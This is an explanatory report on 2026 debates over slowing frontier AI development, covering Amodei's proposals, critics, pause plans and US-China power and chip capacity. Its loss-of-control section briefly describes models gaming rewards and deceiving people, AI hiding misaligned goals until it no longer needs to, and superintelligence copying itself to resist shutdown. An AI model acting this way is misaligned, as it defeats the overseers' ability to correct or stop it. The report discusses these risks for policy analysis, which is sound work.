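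China limits how much American companies can slow down for safety. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks the Americans were trying to avoid. If those risks did not materialize, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

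He therefore asked Washington to protect the lead. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he called for an end to sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and better security at AI companies. He predicted that such measures would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

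Amodei wants an extra year or two, but in May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". The controls would take years to widen that lead, and he thinks a catastrophic swarm may be possible within a year. The lead could therefore cover only part of the slowdown he wants during the most urgent period. For the rest, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it had less to copy.

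### What the other company heads endorsed

Three of Amodei's main competitors backed him the same day, but not all of them made a commitment. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI "will do the same". That committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, but not to a speed limit or the export controls.

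Elon Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had also publicly agreed by that evening (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. In a comparison with Amodei's plan, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that the essay gives government no role and proposes no means of enforcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

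### Five principles for a law

Amodei had published the second part of his essay a few hours before OpenAI's. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the time they start training it or using it internally, even if they never sell it.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
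3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
4. A speed limit would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.
5. An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without safety and security to match.

The government's power to stop training runs is the most far-reaching idea here. Parekh thinks that this power and the capability thresholds together would amount to "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit would slow careful and careless companies alike.

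But a threshold sets no end date for the wait. If good enough safeguards took longer to develop than the lead lasted, the law would require American companies to keep waiting past Amodei's limit on the slowdown. He does not expect to have to choose between waiting and keeping the lead, because he believes that developers can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But if Anthropic stopped alone, the rivals he is worried about would continue developing AI.

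### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. It is also delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In part one of the same post, Parekh cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

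The gap makes some sense if competitors are not waiting at all, since a company that held back every new model for three months might soon lose its lead. It also shows how little a company can do alone. Investors did not seem to mind the cost, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy these practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His reasoning resembles his argument about countries and carries a similar risk, because a company that speeds up to gain influence over safety also makes its competitors hurry.

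### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

Supporters of speed object that Amodei's plan would give up the lead it tries to protect. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by having everyone build on its open-weights models or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both.

The second complaint does not account for Amodei's condition that America should never slow down by more than its lead. The point about open weights is harder to answer. Since nobody can recall an open model after its release, strict rules may well discourage American companies from publishing one. Leavy notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, three billion times in six months. Measuring a lead in months of capability leaves out this kind of influence, which matters most to people like Sacks.

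Trump and Sacks accused Amodei of self-interest, and some people who want much stricter regulation agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic does have a commercial stake in the plan, because export controls and a ban on distillation would weaken Chinese competitors that sell similar models for less. Anthropic also already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of everyone.

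Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply for those jobs, while those who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's own funders. They would also lack the government backing that bank supervisors have, so he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

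Karpf wrote in September, and Amodei's second essay answers part of this objection. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators, and he would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and opposes any liability shield for companies that comply. A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask for a single weak federal law that overrode the states. It is still fair to ask who would pay the evaluators, and how much.

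The politics are difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, reported a "chilly reception" for the new proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing an AI bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

### Whether the lead buys enough time

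Many safety advocates think the plan is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed law but calls the standard that Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate". He argues that, if that is right, Anthropic is making a bad bargain by racing towards superintelligence to spread its practices. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's first essay. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" (post reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

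Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If researchers need another eighteen months to make advanced AI reliably controllable, a two-year lead is enough. If they need ten years, no lead anyone has proposed would be long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time. Nobody has a reliable estimate. Amodei's plan looks best to people who think alignment is difficult but fairly close to being solved.

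Whoever holds a lead may also choose not to use it for safety, as Trump has so far. Controls that widened the gap to two years would not by themselves change his mind or stop American companies from racing one another.

### Holding China back while asking for its help

Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation, but he also wants to keep China behind. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". It cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders. China's commerce ministry objected to Amodei's essay within two days.

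Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. That is plausible if America is willing to trade some of the advantage away. Chinese developers are short of compute, so China would probably want looser chip controls more than anything else America could offer. But Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls", which rules that offer out. China would then need another reason to agree, such as its own fear of losing control of AI.

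A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would give America much more time for safety work, but also give China a stronger reason to act early.

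## The case for slowing down and putting safety first

Supporters of the safety-first position think an AI race would be bad for the United States even if it considered only its own interests. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: China might overtake America, the rivalry might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of what they build. The first two are usual in an arms race, but the third is new, and a lead over China helps with it only if the United States uses that lead to slow down.

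At most one country can win a race to build AI, and it might not be America. Supporters of speed agree, and conclude that America should build faster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, and answer that an American speed-up could persuade it to start. America is already ahead, so it has little to gain from starting a race it might lose.

### How a race could lead to war

A race would speed up military AI, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that feared losing its missiles before it could react might let software make part of the decision to launch them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was losing ground.

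The two sides might also misjudge each other's strength, because AI is hard to count and makes secret cyberattacks easier. A country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised, and both sides might then expect to win.

A state could also start a preventive war because it expects a rival to dominate it soon, as states have done before. There are good reasons to doubt that America or China would do this over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and point out that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

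The historical cases are evidence that states sometimes behave this way, but the claim that AI will frighten them enough to do so again is a forecast.

Some scholars think speed would make war less likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily miscalculate. Her argument counts against a slowdown in which each side remains unsure of the other's capabilities. But if AGI arrived quickly and gave one country a decisive advantage, its rival would be more afraid, even though it would be less uncertain.

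### How people could lose control

The argument about loss of control has several steps, some better supported by evidence than others. The table shows Rendall and colleagues' version.

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to exceed people at most tasks | Fast progress, and AI tools that already help to build AI | When it happens, and whether superintelligence soon follows |
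| Its goals differ from those its makers intended | Current models knowingly break rules to earn rewards | Whether better training fixes this before AI becomes much more capable |
| It seeks power and resists correction | Some current models deceive people, but the case is mostly theoretical: power helps with almost any goal | Whether advanced systems will behave this way |
| People cannot stop it | Mainly analogies, such as small children trying to control an adult | Nearly all of it |
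| Racing makes this more likely | Companies and officials already cite competition as a reason to avoid rules | How much risk the race adds |

Switching the system off may not work, because a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Many researchers take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These estimates are opinions, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk.

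Rendall and colleagues also worry that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This is a reason for common rules, but it also shows that one careful country can achieve little alone.

### Why winning may not be worth it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first grant their opponents almost everything. They suppose that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it, and that a rival is racing or likely to race. They still think racing is a mistake, because alignment would remove only one of five catastrophic risks:

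- Misaligned AI takes power from people.
- Whoever controls an obedient AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A rival starts a war to prevent that.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer control their own institutions.

Obedient AI might help with the other four, but people would also need laws, treaties and new institutions, and legislatures do not debate faster when AI labs speed up.

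Many supporters of speed say that slowing AI would also slow safety work, because researchers need advanced models to study. In their best argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they know less by the time AI reaches any given level. More researchers could make up for the lost time, but companies in a race would have reason to put most of their people and compute into capabilities.

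Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

The paper sums up the choice facing two rivals with numerical payoffs. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After the paper's revisions |
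|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, both countries do best by holding back together, partly because they can then cooperate on safety. But even then, a country whose rival races does better by racing too (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since each country's behaviour affects the other's. So the cases for and against racing both depend on whether the West can influence China.

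### Weakening rules to beat a rival

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that countries compete over AI but argues that dropping safety rules makes them less secure. His reason is that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that removes safeguards to get ahead soon faces others with the same capabilities and has fewer defences at home.

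In the near term, he expects this to help foreign propagandists and hackers. Without rules on labelling AI content, disclosure and liability, they can produce convincing falsehoods on a huge scale. In the medium term, AI could guide a group with modest resources through making a germ more harmful, obtaining its DNA and spreading it. Governments that had stopped checking DNA orders and testing models would have fewer chances to intervene. In the long term, countries racing to AGI would have removed the rules that could make a developer hold back a system it can't control.

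The argument is strongest for rules that protect people regardless of which model an attacker uses. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one even if the customer designed it with a Chinese model. American tests of American models would not stop that customer. The Trump administration's own plan includes DNA screening, so its programme involves less deregulation than Abiri's title suggests.

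He also disputes that rules slow innovation much, and says environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. That comparison is weak because emission limits gave drivers a reason to buy a different product, while a safety test may only delay the same product.

### Regulate, slow down or stop

People who put safety first want quite different policies. Abiri proposes ordinary regulation through testing, screening and liability, with no limit on how fast AI improves. A country could adopt these rules without China's agreement.

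In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's preferred order of events. America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and would also try to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

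AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes Plan A, the deal the group hopes the American and Chinese governments will make. They ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish their research, and companies in other countries catch up. AI keeps improving under a shared limit on its capabilities until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of top human experts. It stays at that level while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment in closely guarded data centres.

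Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he would put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

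*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see and destroy each other's compute but has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling.

Others, including Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep the safe applications they already have. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. In announcing the proposal, MIRI says the halt would cover all work that pushes the frontier of general AI and could last decades. A public statement reported in Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*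 asks for a ban on superintelligence research until there is public approval and broad scientific consensus on safety.

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends largely on whether AI can safely help solve alignment. Under Plan A, people would build AIs as capable as top experts and have them work on the problem, whereas a halt would rule out building such AIs.

### Why years and not months

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not think researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligence, and wants many extra years.

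Kokotajlo argues that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI with the wrong goals could behave well until it no longer needed to. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not notice these until it was too late. He adds that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to retrain with a different design, and that these delays add up. Safety features also take time and compute, much as seat belts add to the price of a car.

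He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but he finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people. These are guesses, but hidden failures are a good reason to distrust a short schedule, because a developer that finds no problems after six months may have missed them rather than solved them.

By this standard, the steps Anthropic has announced achieve very little. Lifland estimates that delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes to put into law would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both figures come from the group's model and are very uncertain.

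More time helps only if researchers use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out what a pause costs. While a developer pauses, it runs no new risk from moving to more capable models, but the models it already has remain dangerous. Call that danger *w* a month, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a rate of *m* a month. A pause of *δ* months then adds a risk of

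*w* × (1 − e<sup>−*mδ*</sup>) / *m*

If research reduces the danger by about 5% a month, a year's pause adds as much risk as nine months at the starting level of danger. The pause is worthwhile if what researchers learn prevents more harm than that later. If they learn nothing and the developer carries on as before, the pause has only added risk.

### Would a pause hand China the lead?

If America paused AI development and China did not, America would soon lose its lead, so the AI Futures Project would have America resume if talks failed. But governments rarely settle anything this complicated in a few months, so America might have to choose between ending the pause early and losing its lead.

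Kokotajlo's main answer is that a pause would also slow the Chinese developers who build on American work, so the lead would last somewhat longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that restraint makes the rival less likely to race at all. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

America could take some safety measures without losing its lead. During the Cold War, it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research in the same way, since no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make an AI obey its makers may also make it more useful to an army.

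### The cost of waiting

Successful delay would also do harm, because some people would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He is an awkward opponent for the safety-first camp because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI.

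Bostrom's argument is about life expectancy. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill her or let her live for 1,000. Even with a 90% chance of death, she would live another 100 years on average. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence can raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. That model leaves out how the gains are shared and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first, but a high risk is often still worth accepting in his more complicated models.

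According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that it leaves out other important factors. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than a decade's delay. Some people alive today also don't want to take the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent", and that the AI race threatens his prospects of reaching 65.

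Supporters of Plan A reply that people would not have to wait long for AI's benefits. In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035 even with the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the Plan A scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year. If that forecast is right, the plan would delay most of the benefits by no more than a few years, although some patients would still die in the meantime. People who want a halt lasting decades cannot make this argument.

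### More rivals and more chips

A long delay could make the problem harder to control. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training that now needs an enormous data centre may one day need only a university's computers. Agreements also collapse, and Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the New START nuclear treaty, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. It argues that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

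Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes what might happen if a deal to slow down collapsed. Countries would have kept adding compute during the slowdown, and they could then use all of it to race faster than before. The AI Futures Project's answer is to let each side destroy the other's new compute if the deal collapses. This could work, but only if both governments were willing to leave their most valuable infrastructure open to attack by a rival.

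The project welcomes some catching up, arguing that a world with many similar AIs is safer than one in which a single company or government has a huge advantage. But without shared rules, more developers at the frontier would mean more chances for an incautious one to make a mistake that is fatal for everyone. Plan A tries to reduce this risk by making research public and holding every developer to the same ceiling.

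### How likely does disaster have to be?

Many experts think the danger is small or too speculative to guide policy. Some expect AI to change the world slowly, because even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if we assume that people cannot conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that someone who rejects one of their five risks may still have reason to worry about the others, although all five depend on AI becoming much more capable.

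These answers justify taking precautions, but the right precaution depends on the size of the risk. Forethought notes that if the current path is 99% likely to end in extinction, a failed deal followed by a faster race can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10%, and progress would otherwise have been gradual, such a failure could make things much worse. The burden of ordinary regulation is small enough to be acceptable even to someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, while a halt of several decades makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is large and that nothing milder would reduce it enough.

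## Whether power and data centres decide who leads

CSIS argues that whoever builds AI's physical infrastructure fastest will win the race. But electricity alone does not decide who leads. China adds several times as much generating capacity each year as the United States, yet in May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Data centres need chips as well as power, and China is short of chips while the United States is short of power.

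### How much power each country adds

At the end of October 2026 China had about 4,160 GW of generating capacity, 10.9% more than a year earlier. Solar and wind made up about three-quarters of the increase of roughly 410 GW. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported these official figures in *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). These totals include batteries, which store electricity but don't produce any. Without batteries, developers added about 38 GW in 2025 and planned 62 GW for 2026. So China is adding between six and eleven times as much. The true gap is a little smaller, because the American figures leave out rooftop solar and the Chinese ones include it.

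The 2026 plan may also prove optimistic. Gearino's *So Much Solar* (2026) found that solar was far ahead among the American plants that opened in the first half of the year, followed by batteries. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* gives the totals as 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Developers often finish projects in December, but at midyear they were still far from completing the plan.

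Capacity is what a power station could produce at full output. Energy is what it actually produces over time, and here China's growth looks much less dramatic. In the first ten months of 2026 its average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, about a third of the time, and 214 hours less than a year before. Capacity rose by 10.9% while running hours fell by 8.2%, which together imply that output grew by only about 1.8%. China's statistics bureau reported the same growth, 1.8%, for the larger producers. (The exact match is partly luck, since the two sets of figures cover slightly different plants.)

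China still has spare generating capacity. It could supply many new data centres by making more use of power plants that stand idle much of the time.

Data centres also need less power than talk of an "electron gap" might suggest. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That increase equals about 59 GW running continuously. The capacity China added in the past year could generate more than twice that much electricity, even if it ran only a third of the time. The hard part is getting enough power to a particular site by a particular date.

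### What an American data centre has to wait for

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) explains why this takes so long in the United States. The table lists its estimates alongside two other common sources of delay, turbines and chips.

| What the developer needs | What it involves | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A site | Land-use and environmental permits from local and state officials | Often several years |
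| Federal approval | An environmental review, if the site is on federal land or needs a federal permit | Sometimes years |
| A grid connection | Approval from the utility | 4–6 years for a new power plant |
| A new transmission line | Approval from state regulators, sometimes in several states | More than 10 years on average |
| Its own power supply | Gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries | Often years for large turbines, which are scarce |
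| Transformers and circuit breakers | Orders from American factories | About 3 years |
| Buildings | Construction, wiring and cooling | 18–24 months for a very large site |
| Chips | Delivery and installation | A few months, if the supplier has any to sell |

Not every project needs everything on the list, and a developer can work on several items at once. But the developer generally needs every approval except the grid connection before construction can start. Anthropic worked out that a gigawatt-scale site would need its permits by 2026 to be running in 2028, so a developer still waiting for permits now will probably miss that date.

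The American grid was not ready for the demand from AI data centres. Electricity use had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, and power companies had got out of the habit of expanding the grid. In 2023 they built 55 miles of high-voltage lines, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year between 2010 and 2014.

Chinese officials typically issue construction permits in three to six months. Anthropic attributes this speed partly to laxer standards but mostly to politics. Beijing sets deadlines for city governments, which depend on land and building projects for much of their income. Many officials skirt environmental reviews. Anthropic does not want the United States to copy any of these practices.

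China has no obvious advantage once construction starts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres from satellite images, reports in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that workers began clearing land for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building opened 20 months later, and by August 2026 the site was using 170 megawatts (MW). Elon Musk's company bought the building for its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis in March 2025, and by August 2026 it had 946 MW of computing equipment there.

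It got there partly by not waiting for grid power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) says the company installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the turbines had no permits. State officials confirmed 46 turbines, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from May. When the NAACP asked a court to shut them down immediately, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

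Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A developer should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for turbines that arrive this year. The estimate also implies that China's cheap electricity is worth less to an AI company than it seems.

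### What Anthropic asked for and what Washington did

Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. It thought training a single frontier model would take a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies at the frontier, training would take 20–25 GW in total, and the rest would go to inference, which means running finished models for users.

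The total looks rather high next to the IEA's projection. On that projection, if the United States keeps almost half of the world's data-centre power use, all American data centres together will draw an average of about 50 GW in 2030, two years later. But the 2027 forecast for single sites now looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at 1,037 MW, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 should reach about 1,500 MW early in 2027.

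Anthropic's report had two parts. The first covered a few giant training sites. Anthropic wanted the government to lease military and Energy Department land for them, so that developers could avoid local zoning, and to review the environmental effects of data centres in general before anyone had picked a site. It also wanted the Energy Department to approve some power lines in place of state regulators and, as a last resort, to make utilities connect critical projects. The second part covered the whole country and proposed quicker permits for power plants, government loans for factories that make transformers and turbines, and training for electricians.

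Washington has done much of this. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to simplify reviews of large data centres and to open federal land to them, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites. On 3 December 2026 he signed a permitting reform law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (The White House, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*, 2026). The House had passed it by 249 votes to 176 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

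The new law sets deadlines for federal reviews. It also gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue, and makes it harder for courts to stop construction, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026). Officials think it could unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment. At the signing, Trump said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one, though most of China's new capacity is solar and wind.

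It is hard to see any effect of the July 2025 orders in the figures so far. Developers had already begun the three largest American sites, at New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene in Texas. The new power plants of 2025 were mostly solar farms and batteries that developers had planned earlier. The law is only a few days old, and a federal deadline does not help when a county refuses to rezone land.

The administration has also slowed some kinds of power, which a government that cared only about speed would not do. In 2025 it ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a 715 MW offshore wind farm that was mostly complete. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, found that developers cancelled 13.1 GW of planned clean power in 2025 and only 1.5 GW of fossil power. The cancelled clean capacity was about twice the new gas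 capacity that developers planned to open in 2026. Taylor and Reolfi think recent federal policy is one reason developers are turning back to fossil fuels.

### Chips and the power to run them

The amount of compute a country can use depends on whichever it has less of, chips or power:

*usable compute* = min(*N*, *P* / *w*) × *q*

Here *N* is the number of chips available, *P* is the power set aside for them, *w* is the power needed by each chip and its share of the server, and *q* is the performance of each chip. The country can therefore power *P* / *w* chips. Once it can power every chip it has, extra electricity adds no computing capacity.

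For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Their combined performance would equal that of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, so *q* is about 0.59 H100-equivalents. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 113,000 chips use 170 MW, so *w* is about 1.5 kilowatts. The table shows what happens as China sets aside more power or Huawei makes more chips.

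| Power set aside | Chips Huawei makes | Chips this could power | Usable compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.5 million | 0.7 million | 390,000 |
| 10 GW | 1.5 million | 6.7 million | 880,000 |
| 20 GW | 1.5 million | 13.3 million | 880,000 |
| 10 GW | 3 million | 6.7 million | 1,760,000 |

All of Huawei's 2026 chips need only about 2.3 GW of power, well under 1% of the generating capacity China added in the past year. Raising the power available to them from 10 GW to 20 GW would therefore add no compute, while doubling the number of chips would double it. The calculation is rough because newer chips use different amounts of power. China also has other chip makers and some Nvidia chips, so its total compute is larger than Huawei's chips alone provide. But China would need vastly more chips before electricity became the limit.

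More money for Huawei's factories would not quickly solve the problem either. Epoch AI thinks the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies have only begun to make this memory in quantity.

In the United States the situation is nearly the reverse. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 26 times as many as Huawei. Running them all at the efficiency of Colossus 2 would take nearly 20 GW. If three-quarters of them went to American sites, those sites would need about 15 GW, not counting cooling. The new American power plants planned for 2026 would supply about 21 GW on average, assuming that solar farms produce a quarter of their rated output, wind farms a third and gas plants all of it. Homes, factories and cars need some of that too. So CSIS has a point about the United States, where a power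 shortage could leave chips waiting in warehouses.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the effect of the chip shortage. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, made this estimate by counting cooling towers in satellite images to identify the buildings that hold AI chips, then using Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

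| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power in use | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is about 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

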